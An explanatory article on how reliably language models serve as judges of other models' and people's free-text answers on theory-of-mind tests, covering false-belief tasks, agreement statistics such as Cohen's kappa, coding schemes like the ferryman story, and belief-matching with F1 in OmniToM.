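# How reliably AI models judge other models' reasoning about minds

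## Theory-of-mind tests and why models are used to mark them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and feelings to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. The term dates from a 1978 article about chimpanzees. Psychologists have since built hundreds of tests for it, most of them for children, and in recent years researchers have given similar tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these tests require an answer in the model's own words, so someone has to decide whether the answer is right. Increasingly, another language model does this. The model that marks the answer is the *judge*, and the model that wrote it is the *candidate*.

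The best-known test is the false-belief task, in which the reader predicts what someone will think or do when they hold a belief the reader knows is wrong. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced it in 1983, and a 1985 version about Sally and Anne became the standard. In a minimal story of this type, Alice puts a ball in a box while Bob watches. Bob leaves the room, Alice moves the ball to a basket, and Bob comes back. The reader then has to say where Bob will look for the ball and why.

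Bob should look in the box, because he saw the ball go in and did not see it come out. A candidate might give any of these answers:

- Right place, sound reason: "In the box, because he was out of the room when Alice moved the ball."
- Right place, wrong reason: "In the box, because the ball is still there."
- Wrong place: "In the basket, because that is where the ball is."
- Right place, invented motive: "In the box, where he last saw it. He wants to check on the ball because he suspects Alice is jealous."

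An *unsupported claim* is a statement about someone's mental state that the story neither establishes nor rules out, such as that Bob suspects Alice of jealousy. It is harder to mark than a plain error because the rest of the answer is correct.

### Why free text needs a marker that can read

Test designers can avoid the difficulty by offering choices. If the model being tested must reply A for the box or B for the basket, a program can compare that letter with the stored answer. Most theory-of-mind tests for models work this way. *AffToM* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can tell how people in videos feel and what they think others feel, lists six earlier tests of social or video understanding, all multiple choice. In *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), each question has two possible answers. In one story, a can of crisps contains mould and Mary carries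 the can to the till. The model must say whether she is aware of the mould and whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould.

The multiple-choice format is convenient but has drawbacks. Three of the four answers about Bob choose the box, so a program that checks only the letter gives all three full marks. The options can also give away the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without being given the question. It reached 83% on a two-option test of truthfulness, where guessing would give 50%, and 41% on a ten-option test of academic knowledge, where guessing would give 10%. Neither is a theory-of-mind test, but the weakness comes from the format. Hu and colleagues screened for it by having a language model guess from the text alone, without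 the video, and favouring questions on which its guesses spread evenly over the options.

Asking for free text removes the clues but brings back the marking problem. Chandak and colleagues define marking as deciding whether a response belongs to a question's set of correct responses. If the set has one member, a program can compare strings. In mathematics, a program can often check that two expressions are equal. In ordinary language, the set holds more paraphrases than anyone can list. "The box", "where he left it" and "not the basket, he knows nothing about that" all give the same answer about where Bob will look, even though the last contains the word "basket". Counting shared words does not help much either, because "he saw Alice move it" and "he never saw Alice move it" differ by only one word but have opposite meanings.

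People can mark such answers, but slowly. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, human markers spent more than a minute on each response when checking answers to academic questions against reference answers. At one minute each, marking twenty candidates' answers to a thousand questions would take over 330 hours, and a developer who changes a model every week would have to repeat that work each time. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the main early argument for using a model instead, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. When GPT-4 chose between pairs of chatbot answers, it agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. That figure measures agreement on general preferences between chatbots in 2023, so it does not by itself show that a model can judge whether an explanation of Bob's behaviour is sound.

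### Forms of judging

The simplest verdict is pass or fail. It suits a narrow question, such as whether the candidate correctly said where Bob would go, and it forces the judge to either pass or fail mixed answers like the one about jealousy.

A numerical score allows partial credit. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) asked models what a character believed and then why. They gave two points when the answer and reasoning were both correct, one when the reasoning was nearly correct or the model corrected itself in response to the follow-up question, and none when the reasoning was wrong. For example, one version of Anthropic's Claude answered that a man who had just put toys in a box and labelled it "nike shoes" would believe it held shoes. When asked why, it reversed its answer and earned one point.

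Hu and colleagues used a longer scale. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, scored each open answer from 1 to 5 for naming the right emotion and from 1 to 5 for staying faithful to the facts. The candidates ranked differently on open questions than on multiple choice. MiniCPM-V-4.5 answered about 50% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but had the lowest average on the open ones, 1.40. Ministral-3-3B came last on multiple choice, at 33%, but scored 1.56 on the open questions. The scores alone don't show how much of that reversal comes from the candidates and how much from the judge.

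Rating scales can also lead a judge to combine qualities that should be scored separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a template for a single score from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A judge using it can give marks for clarity to a clearly written answer that wrongly says Bob will look in the basket.

In a third form, the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. Zheng and colleagues noted that this can detect small differences that separate scores miss, and that scores are more likely to shift when the judge model changes. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten candidates to 190 for twenty. The choice can also depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its choice in only 65% of cases. And a comparison only gives a relative result, so if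 both candidates say Bob will look in the basket, the judge may still pick one as better.

Any of these forms can be used with or without an *answer key*, a reference answer or list of reference beliefs against which the judge marks the output. A judge with a key only has to decide whether two texts agree, rather than solve the problem itself. Chandak and colleagues measured the difference on mathematics problems using Scott's pi, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a key scored 0.97, while DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters and no key, scored 0.72. Zheng and colleagues had earlier found the same effect in GPT-4, which accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems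 when asked directly, but was misled by the wrong answers it was judging.

These results come from questions with one correct answer. For their tests in ordinary language, Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions because they lacked a unique answer or made no sense without the answer options. "Where will Bob look?" would pass that filter, but "Why?" might not. An answer key that reads "because he did not see the ball move" will match the gist of several explanations, and it leaves unclear how to mark an answer that adds a motive. Psychologists handle such cases with a coding scheme, a set of written rules and examples that define which kinds of free-text answer count as correct.

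### The same verdict and the right verdict

A judge is reliable if it gives the same answer the same verdict each time, and valid if the verdict is right. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links each property to a kind of error. Random error makes repeated verdicts scatter, which harms reliability, while systematic error pushes verdicts in one direction, which harms validity. For example, a judge that passes every answer mentioning the box is perfectly reliable but not valid, because it passes those answers even when they give a wrong reason, such as "because the ball is still there".

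In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a judge that keeps giving the same verdict to a thermometer stuck on one reading. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording or layout and should not have affected the verdict. Others changed what the claim covered or how firmly it committed, and human annotators decided which way the verdict should move. At settings where the judges were stable, they kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. These rates may not hold for stories about beliefs. Still, "he saw Alice move it" and "he never saw Alice move it" differ by one word, and a judge that misses such edits will be consistently wrong.

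Greater consistency is weak evidence of greater accuracy. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency when the answers were reordered from 65% to 77.5% by showing it worked examples, but warned that the gain might not mean better verdicts.

Checking validity requires a standard, which is nearly always a set of human verdicts. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that these verdicts deserve so much trust. They looked at how researchers used one popular collection of human ratings of news summaries. In three papers that tested judges on its "fluency" ratings, the judges were given the original definition with irrelevant material added in one, a new definition in another, and no definition in the third. Agreement between a judge and a human means little if the two were answering different questions. Anyone who compares verdicts on the jealousy answer will have the same problem unless they first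 decide whether to deduct marks for an invented motive.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose that a human and a judge each mark the same 100 answers about Bob as pass or fail.

| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which the two markers give the same verdict, here 75 plus 5, or 80%. This matches the headline figure for GPT-4 in 2023. It is less impressive than it sounds because most of the answers are good, and two markers who pass nearly everything will often agree even if they don't read the answers.

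Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The judge passes 90% of the answers and the human 80%. If they marked independently at those rates, both would pass 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and both would fail 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so chance alone gives 74%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was achievable:

(0.80 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. If a human passes 80 of 100 answers, a judge that passes all 100 will agree with the human 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

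Values as low as 0.23 occur in practice. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven models with human markers on 20 collections of language tasks, none of them a standard theory-of-mind test. When the verdict was a category rather than a grade, GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.84 on whether a response followed an instruction to −0.24 on a set of conversations rated for safety. Because the spread is so wide, the average is a poor guide to any particular task, and the researchers advise checking a judge against human verdicts on the task at hand.

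Two further figures show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, which kappa does not. Both treat the human verdict as correct. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, which in the table is 75 of 80, or about 94%. *Specificity* is the share of incorrect answers that it fails, which is 5 of 20, or 25%. The judge passes 75 correct answers and 15 incorrect ones, so it reports a success rate of 90% for a candidate whose true rate is 80%. A statistical correction can reduce this error once somebody has measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

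Real AI judges can also err towards passing wrong answers. Chandak and colleagues examined the mistakes that DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made when marking academic questions without an answer key. In more than 80% of them, the judge had marked a wrong answer as correct.

Sensitivity and specificity have another advantage over a single figure for agreement, which is that they don't depend directly on how often the candidate is right. If the judge in the table marked a weaker candidate, one that is right only half the time, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, agreement would drop from 80% to about 59% and kappa from 0.23 to about 0.19. Even so, neither rate is a fixed property of a judge. A judge may catch every wrong answer of "in the basket", which is easy to mark as wrong, and still pass every invented motive, so its specificity depends on which wrong answers the candidate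 tends to give.

### Whether the tests measure theory of mind

Researchers dispute what theory-of-mind tests measure when a language model takes them, and even perfect marking cannot fix a poor test. Part of the problem predates language models. *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 220 measures for children, in which three quarters covered only beliefs and only a fifth came with any evidence of reliability or validity.

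Models may pass theory-of-mind tests because the tests were in their training data. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Michal Kosinski tried to rule this out by having an assistant write forty new false-belief tasks, on which GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman slightly altered familiar stories so that the character no longer held a false belief. GPT-3.5, which had passed the originals, often answered as if the character still did.

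Newer models are more robust, but they still fail on some altered stories. De Haan and colleagues found near-perfect scores on the Sally-Anne stories for Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, but almost none of these models earned any points on four of fourteen altered stories. In one, the absent character had left a flower on top of a chest, not inside it. In its reasoning trace, the written steps a model produces before its final answer, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and reached the wrong conclusion. De Haan and colleagues attribute the failures more to difficulty picturing the room than to memorised patterns. Either way, success on the standard story did not predict success on a similar one.

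*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, November 2026) examines how a model gets the standard story right internally. The researchers worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and traced the effect of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. One group of heads responds when a representation no longer matches the world, whether that representation is a character's belief, an old photograph or a copied variable in a computer program. A photograph taken before Alice moved the ball still shows it in the box, and the model processes that photograph and Bob's belief with much the same mechanism. Injecting the signal from photograph problems into belief problems shifted the model's answers slightly more than injecting the signal from other belief problems did.

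This is good evidence that a model can pass the classic task without a mechanism specialised for reasoning about minds, but it doesn't prove that models have no such mechanism. The study used only three story templates and two fairly small models, and the authors say that belief-specific mechanisms may exist alongside what they found.

Other critics accept that models can predict what people think but question whether models use those predictions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama-2 70B predicted that move correctly 97% of the time but played about as badly as someone choosing at random. Gu and colleagues found a smaller gap of this kind in stronger models, including GPT-5. These models were over 95% correct on whether Mary knows about the mould, but far less accurate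 on whether she will pay.

Such results have led some researchers to replace stories with games. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, by Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), two copies of a model, each with a different profession, must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither knew, it struggled unless prompted to think about what the other player knew.

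## Marking free-text answers with a coding scheme

A judge with a coding scheme does not have to decide for itself what counts as a good explanation. In *Automatic Scoring of an Open-Response Measure of Advanced Mind-Reading*, Wang, Dsouza and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a direct test of how well this works for theory of mind, which they call mind-reading. Their judges marked people's short explanations of characters' thoughts and feelings, and the team compared the marks with those of trained human coders. The study did not test the judges on candidate models' answers. The best judge, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with extra training on the task, gave the same mark as the human coders on 92.8% of answers, a strong result for a model from 2024. The team also claims that this judge was more reliable than trained coders, but has much less evidence for that.

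### The ferryman story

Most children pass the standard false-belief task by the age of six, so it cannot measure differences between adults. To make a harder test, the team collected true stories from 17- and 18-year-olds and selected ten. They used each storyteller's own account of what the people in the story thought and felt as the standard for a correct answer. 1,733 participants aged 13 to 30 read the stories, at school or online, and answered one question about each in their own words.

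One storyteller visited a theme park's Halloween dungeon. She has sensory needs and found it so loud that she kept her fingers in her ears, which made her self-conscious. At a boat ride, an actor playing a limping ferryman noticed, hobbled off and brought her a packet of earplugs. She gave him a thumbs up. He grinned and went back to warning the passengers, hardly breaking character. The question is why she appreciated that he stayed in character.

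A correct answer needs one idea, that he helped her without drawing attention to her needs. Many wordings will do. The coding scheme sorts typical answers like this:

- He helped discreetly and did not make her feel awkward: pass.
- He did not spoil the immersion for her or the other visitors: fail. This was a side benefit, and not the main reason she was grateful.
- It made her feel included: fail. The earplugs would have done that even if he had dropped the act.
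- It kept things fun: fail. This describes the situation and leaves out her point of view.

The answer about immersion is sensible and consistent with the story, so a judge without the scheme could easily pass it. It fails because the storyteller had a different reason, which a reader can work out by thinking about her self-consciousness. The answer about feeling included fails on a subtler point, because it explains why she was glad of the earplugs but not why she was glad that he stayed in character. Both distinctions are much finer than the one between a box and a basket.

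The scheme is less helpful for catching invented motives. It requires an answer to contain one correct part, but the extract that Wang and colleagues published has no rule for answers that also add an unsupported claim, such as that the ferryman had once had the same difficulty himself. Read literally, the scheme accepts such answers. A judge could therefore match the human coders perfectly on this test and still let unsupported claims through.

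Applying the scheme takes people a long time. One lead coder and four trained coders marked the answers. Each trained coder needed at least 14 hours of practice to reach a Cohen's kappa above 0.7 with the lead coder. They then spent an average of 33 seconds on each answer, or about 158 hours on the whole set. Coders periodically re-marked one another's work, and the lead coder settled disagreements. On average, 41% of participants passed an item, ranging from 58% on item 2 to 16% on item 5.

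### Prompts, examples and extra training

The judge received a general instruction, followed by the story, the question, the coding scheme and one participant's answer. It returned 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

Wang and colleagues first varied the layout of the prompt, using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This made little difference to accuracy, measured as percentage agreement with the human marks, which was 82% with plain text, 83% with JSON and 84% with XML. JSON and XML label each part of a text so that a program can tell the story from the scheme. The researchers then tried shortening the scheme. The full version gave 88%, a summary written by GPT-4o gave 86%, and a paraphrased summary gave 85%. They were surprised that the full version did best, because human coders had found it hard to apply consistently. A summary may well drop the borderline cases, such as the answer about feeling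 included, where a judge most needs guidance.

Gaps of one or two points between prompts may be due to chance. The team held back a tenth of the data for testing, or about 173 answers per item. If they compared the prompts on those answers, a two-point gap is about 35 answers out of 1,730. It is safe to conclude only that shortening the scheme did not help.

Adding marked examples to the prompt did not help much either. GPT-4o scored 89.4% with no examples, 89.5% with ten per item and 88.2% with fifty. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 79.7%, 81.4% and 80.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a few examples help and that adding more may not, but GPT-4o's gain from ten examples is about two answers in the whole test set. Accuracy on single items changed more. With ten examples, GPT-4o rose from 78.1% to 85.0% on item 8 and fell from 88.5% to 83.9% on item 1.

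Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task, had a much larger effect. GPT-4o rose from 89.4% to 92.8%, with a kappa of 0.83, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 79.7% to 90.5%. Because of OpenAI's limits, the team could train these two models on at most fifty marked answers per item, the same number they had tried in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini reached 80.1% with fifty examples in the prompt, compared with 90.5% after training on fifty.

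Fine-tuning also narrowed the differences between models. Without it, accuracy ranged from 50.0% for Longformer, a small model from 2020, to 89.4% for GPT-4o. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B scored 64.3% and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 81.5%. After fine-tuning, all the models scored between 83.8% and 92.8%, with Llama at 91.1%. The team trained the open models on about 1,390 answers per item, far more than OpenAI allowed. They also doubled that data by having GPT-4o reword every answer, which raised Longformer from 86.7% to 91.6% and Phi-3.5 from 83.8% to 90.1% but lowered Llama from 91.1% to 90.5%.

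These gains were measured on new answers to the same ten stories the models had trained on, marked with the same schemes. For a new story with no marked answers yet, the results without examples or fine-tuning are a better guide, and they depend heavily on the choice of model.

### Why accuracy misleads on hard items

Average accuracy also does not show how much the items differ. The table compares three judges with a trivial rule that always gives the more common mark for each item.

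| Item | Participants who passed | Always giving the commoner mark | GPT-4o-mini, no examples | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7% | 56.7% | 80.4% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| 2 | 58.3% | 58.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 91.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.8% | 83.9% | 90.2% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 42.1% | 57.9% | 82.1% | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 16.1% | 83.9% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 94.8% |
| 6 | 51.4% | 51.4% | 83.9% | 91.9% | 93.6% |
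| 7 | 30.7% | 69.3% | 81.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 64.3% | 73.5% | 78.1% | 85.0% |
| 9 | 20.8% | 79.2% | 65.5% | 95.9% | 97.1% |
| 10 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 83.3% | 90.2% | 96.5% |
| Mean | 41.1% | 63.6% | 79.7% | 89.4% | 92.8% |

Only about 21% of participants passed item 9, so a judge that failed everyone would score about 79%. GPT-4o-mini scored 65.5%. The pass rate comes from all 1,733 participants and the accuracy probably comes from the held-back tenth, but a slightly different sample can't explain a gap of nearly 14 points. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 64.3% without fine-tuning, which is about what the trivial rule achieves.

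The figures for item 9 also show that GPT-4o-mini was too lenient. It gave the wrong mark to 34.5% of answers, but only 20.8% of answers were correct. Even if it failed every correct answer, the incorrect answers it passed must have made up at least 13.7% of the total. The true share is probably much higher. If its sensitivity was 90%, it passed about 41% of the incorrect answers, a specificity of 59%. Longformer's results before fine-tuning fit the same pattern even more clearly. It scored 22.3% on item 5 and 28.5% on item 9, and did best on items that most people passed, as a model would if it passed nearly everything. Chandak and colleagues found the same leniency in judges marking academic questions without an answer key.

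Kappa allows a fairer comparison between items because it corrects for chance agreement. Wang and colleagues did not publish it item by item for the main test, but it can be roughly estimated by assuming that GPT-4o passed the same share of answers as the human coders. Without examples, GPT-4o's accuracy was 87.3% on item 5 and 78.1% on item 8. Chance agreement would be about 73% on item 5 and 54% on item 8, so kappa comes to roughly 0.53 and 0.52. The judge was therefore about equally weak on both items, although its accuracy differed by nine points. Fine-tuning helped more on item 5, raising the estimate to 0.81, compared with 0.67 on item 8.

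### The comparison with trained coders

The team claims that the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, agreed with the lead coder better than two trained coders did on most items. The comparison came from an effort to correct inconsistent marking. Spot checks during the marking had shown that two of the four trained coders no longer applied the scheme to certain items as they had in training. The team had the judge re-mark those items, and the lead coder decided every case in which the judge and the coder disagreed.

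| Coder | Item | Coder's kappa with lead coder | Judge's kappa with lead coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.791 | 0.906 |
| A | 5 | 0.873 | 0.786 |
| A | 6 | 0.758 | 0.837 |
| B | 1 | 0.929 | 0.971 |
| B | 2 | 0.756 | 0.878 |
| B | 3 | 0.889 | 0.845 |
| B | 5 | 0.974 | 0.638 |
| B | 8 | 0.580 | 0.928 |
| B | 10 | 0.833 | 0.889 |

The judge did better in six of the nine comparisons. Wang and colleagues name item 5 as the only exception, but the judge also did worse on item 3. They count item 7 among its successes, although their table has no figures for items 4, 7 or 9. On item 5, the judge did worse than both coders, and much worse than coder B.

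The selection of coders and items is a bigger problem than their number. The team compared the judge only with the two coders they already knew had drifted, on items that were re-marked because of that drift. A fair test would have drawn answers at random from all four coders' work and had the lead coder mark them without seeing anyone else's marks.

The kappa values are also hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues' description of them cannot be literally true. They write that they calculated the values only for answers on which the judge and the coder had initially disagreed. When two markers disagree on a pass-or-fail answer, the lead coder must side with exactly one of them. Over a set of such answers, if one marker agrees with the lead coder more often than chance, the other must agree less often than chance and have a negative kappa. But both values are positive in every row of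 the table.

The team may instead have used all the answers, taking the lead coder's decision where the judge and coder disagreed and assuming their shared mark was correct everywhere else. Any mistake they both made would then count as agreement with the lead coder, and both kappas would be too high.

The exercise supports a more modest use of the judge, which is to re-mark a coder's work and pass the disagreements to a senior colleague. On item 8, coder B's kappa with the lead coder had fallen to 0.580, while the judge's was 0.928. A judge used this way can catch such drift even if it is no better than a careful coder.

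### Earlier work on children's answers

Some of the same researchers had been automating this kind of marking since 2020, with smaller models and younger participants. In *What is on your mind?*, Kovatchev, Smith and colleagues (2020) collected 11,311 answers that children aged 7 to 14 gave on two established tests, one using short stories and the other clips from a silent comedy. Trained researchers marked each answer 0, 1 or 2. On a question about why the men in a clip hid, "they didn't want the woman to find them" earned two points and "they didn't want the woman to see them" earned one. The best system, a small language model called DistilBERT that the team trained on the marked answers, matched the human mark 91% of the time.

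The team then had experts sort 220 of DistilBERT's errors into categories, which could overlap. Of these errors, 46% involved uncommon answers, and 28% involved answers that looked like ones deserving a different mark. In 23%, the child had used mental-state language that went beyond the story or did not suit it, such as "The burglar doesn't want to get shot". This is direct evidence that automated markers get some unsupported claims wrong in a theory-of-mind test. It does not show that such claims are harder to mark than other answers, because that depends on how often children make them overall.

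A follow-up showed that testing a system on familiar data can easily overstate its accuracy. In *Can vectors read minds better than experts?*, Kovatchev, Smith and colleagues (2021) enlarged the training set with altered copies of real answers, for example by swapping in synonyms or adding "I think" at the start. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false identifications of each grade. F1 rose from 0.925 to 0.985 on held-out answers from the original collection, but only from 0.889 to 0.898 on answers from 1,020 children at other schools.

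Devine, Kovatchev and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Systems for Automated Measurement*, tested whether automated marks were good enough for psychological research. They trained DistilBERT on one group of 1,135 children and tested it on a second group of 1,020. Its agreement with human markers averaged 0.86 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, and ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across questions. They also compared the marks with teachers' ratings of how well each child got on with others. After allowing for age, vocabulary and other differences, the link was about as strong for the automated marks (0.30) as for the human ones (0.28). This is a better check than agreement alone, because a system could match most human marks and still miss the differences between children that make the test useful.

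Devine and colleagues also tried a cruder rule that credited any mention of a character's mental state, whether or not it fit the story. Scores under that rule did not behave like a measure of a single ability. An AI judge that rewards answers for containing "she thinks" or "he wants" would have the same weakness.

Similar results have come from another language and a wider range of ages. *TrAIngles* describes a tool for scoring a task in which people describe animated triangles in their own words. Their answers show whether they attribute mental states to the triangles. The tool uses language models fine-tuned on about 11,000 answers from 581 Italian speakers aged 8 to 81. The paper reports agreement with human ratings above 0.80 on several measures in every age group.

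### Human-written answers and the role of the scheme

All these systems marked answers written by people. Researchers who test models with open questions often still mark the answers by hand. Bujka, Lukács and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, gave five models stories from a standard test and had a person score the replies from 0 to 2. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) instead used GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to judge models' answers to the same kind of story. The two judges agreed on 86% to 100% of each model's answers. But their agreement does not show that either was right, and the percentages are consistent with only 14 answers per model.

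A judge's accuracy may fall when it moves from people's answers to models' answers, partly because models' answers are longer. The children in the 2020 study wrote about ten words per answer, and when a child gave several explanations, the coders scored the best one. DistilBERT already had difficulty with answers that gave several explanations, which made up 17% of the errors that the experts examined. A language model asked about the ferryman can write a whole paragraph that mentions discretion, immersion, kindness and fun. That paragraph passes under a rule that requires only one correct part, even though the model may not have identified which reason mattered.

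Wang and colleagues also leave open whether their judges reason about minds or only follow a detailed coding scheme. Some of their results show that high accuracy does not require understanding the story. They trained separate classifiers for each item from BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from 2018 and 2019. The classifiers received only the participant's answer, without the story, the question or the scheme, and still scored between 90.2% and 92.0%. They had presumably learned which words and phrases tend to appear in correct answers to each question. *Measure Children's Mindreading Ability with Machine Reading* (2023) criticised the earlier scorers of children's answers for not using the stories and clips, and added features from both.

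GPT-4o, by contrast, scored 89.4% without any marked examples. It had no chance to learn which phrases go with a pass, so it must have used the text in its prompt. That prompt contained both the story and a coding scheme listing acceptable answers, and matching an answer to the list may not require working out why the woman was grateful. It is therefore still unclear whether a judge needs to be able to solve an item itself. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by giving GPT-4o only the story or only the scheme, but they report neither test.

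## Matching a model's account of beliefs to an answer key

A test can ask a model to list what each character in a story believes, rather than predict where a character will look, and have a judge compare the list with an answer key. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) does this with 895 short stories and a key of 22,343 beliefs. Because its judge marks the output of models rather than people, it gives more direct evidence of how well models judge other models than the studies of coding schemes do. The judge, GPT-5, agreed with human markers about as often as the humans agreed with one another. However, scores are comparable only between candidates marked by the same judge against the same key. Changing the judge alone raised scores by 14 to 19 points.

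The stories come from ToMBench, an earlier multiple-choice test, and cover false beliefs, hints, tactless remarks, persuasion and similar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answer key. It also labelled each belief on seven attributes, such as whether it is true and who else shares it, and candidates have to supply those labels in a second part of the test. A program can mark the labels by exact match, so only the lists need a judge. The paper came out in May 2026 and was revised in November. Its models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

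### Earlier scoring by text similarity

Researchers used to mark free-text answers about beliefs with simpler programs. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANTOM*, wrote questions about conversations that people join and leave. In one conversation, Kailey goes for coffee while Linda tells the others about her golden retriever, and the candidate is asked what breed Kailey thinks the dog is. A program turned the candidate's answer and two reference answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. In the first reference answer, Kailey does not know the breed, and in the second, she thinks it is a golden retriever. The candidate passed if its answer was closer to the first.

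This method sometimes accepted nonsense, because an answer that only repeated the characters' names could be closer to the correct reference answer than to the wrong one. Kim and colleagues therefore added a second score that measured how many words an answer shared with the correct reference, although a good paraphrase may share few of them.

In 2026, Lukas Frei reran a fifth of the test on newer models, using GPT-5.4-nano as a judge in place of the old scoring. Frei's *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports that GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in 67.4% of scenarios, compared with 12.3% for the best model in 2023 and 87.5% for people. These gaps are not exact, because Frei changed the scoring as well as the models, and the human figure dates from 2023.

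### How the matching works

In OmniToM, the candidate returns a table in which each row names a character and states one thing that character believes. Facts that the story narrates go under a special heading, "world". The judge sees the story, the candidate's table and the key, and writes beside each row how many rows in the other table mean the same. It follows these rules:

- A row can match only a row for the same character. "Alice moves the object to the safe" is correct as a fact about the world but wrong as one of Bob's beliefs, because he had left.
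- Each row normally takes its single closest match, and two rows cannot claim the same one. Repeating a belief in other words therefore earns nothing.
- A compound row, which states several beliefs at once, can match two or three rows if each covers a different part of it.
- The matches count in both directions, so every row in the key also gets a number.

The score combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the candidate's rows that match something in the key, and falls when the candidate invents beliefs. Recall is the share of the key's rows that the candidate covers, and falls when it leaves beliefs out. F1 combines them:

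F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both are high. The team calculates it for each story and then averages across stories.

In one story, Xiao Hong wants a bigger office, which a colleague, Xiao Li, occupies. The key and the candidate's table each have six rows. One row in the key, "Xiao Hong needs the bigger office that Xiao Li occupies", matches two of the candidate's rows, one about wanting the office and one about who occupies it. This compound row counts once because the formula uses only whether a row has a match. All six of the candidate's rows match, so precision is 1. The candidate's table omits that the two are colleagues, so recall is 5/6 and F1 is 0.91.

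The written instructions have no rule for a row that combines a correct claim with an incorrect one. If a candidate writes "Bob thinks the object is in the box and suspects Alice of wanting it", a judge may match the row on its first half. The invented suspicion then doesn't lower precision, as it would if it were in a separate row.

### A worked example

One of the paper's sample keys covers a version of the Alice and Bob story in which Bob leaves and Alice moves an object from a box to a safe. Its 21 rows list seven facts about the world, eight of Alice's beliefs and six of Bob's. Suppose a candidate reproduces the whole key except that it omits one of Bob's beliefs and invents another.

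| Key: what Bob believes | Candidate: what Bob believes | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is in the room | Alice is in the room | Yes |
| There is a box in the room | There is a box in the room | Yes |
| There is a safe in the room | There is a safe in the room | Yes |
| The object is in the box | (missing) | No |
| Alice thinks the object is in the box | Alice thinks the object is in the box | Yes |
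| Alice thinks Bob thinks the object is in the box | Alice thinks Bob thinks the object is in the box | Yes |
| (not in the key) | Alice wants the object for herself | No |

Of the candidate's 21 rows, 20 match, so precision is 20/21. The candidate covers 20 of the key's 21 rows, so recall is also 20/21. F1 is therefore 0.952, or 95.2 on the paper's percentage scale.

That is a very high score for a candidate that left out the one belief a false-belief task is meant to test. It would score the same if the extra row said that Bob thinks the object is in the safe, the classic wrong answer. Every row has equal weight, and a third of the rows in this key only restate the story. On Bob's rows alone, F1 falls to 83.3. Bawatneh and colleagues report separate scores for narrated facts and characters' beliefs, and find that candidates do worse on the beliefs.

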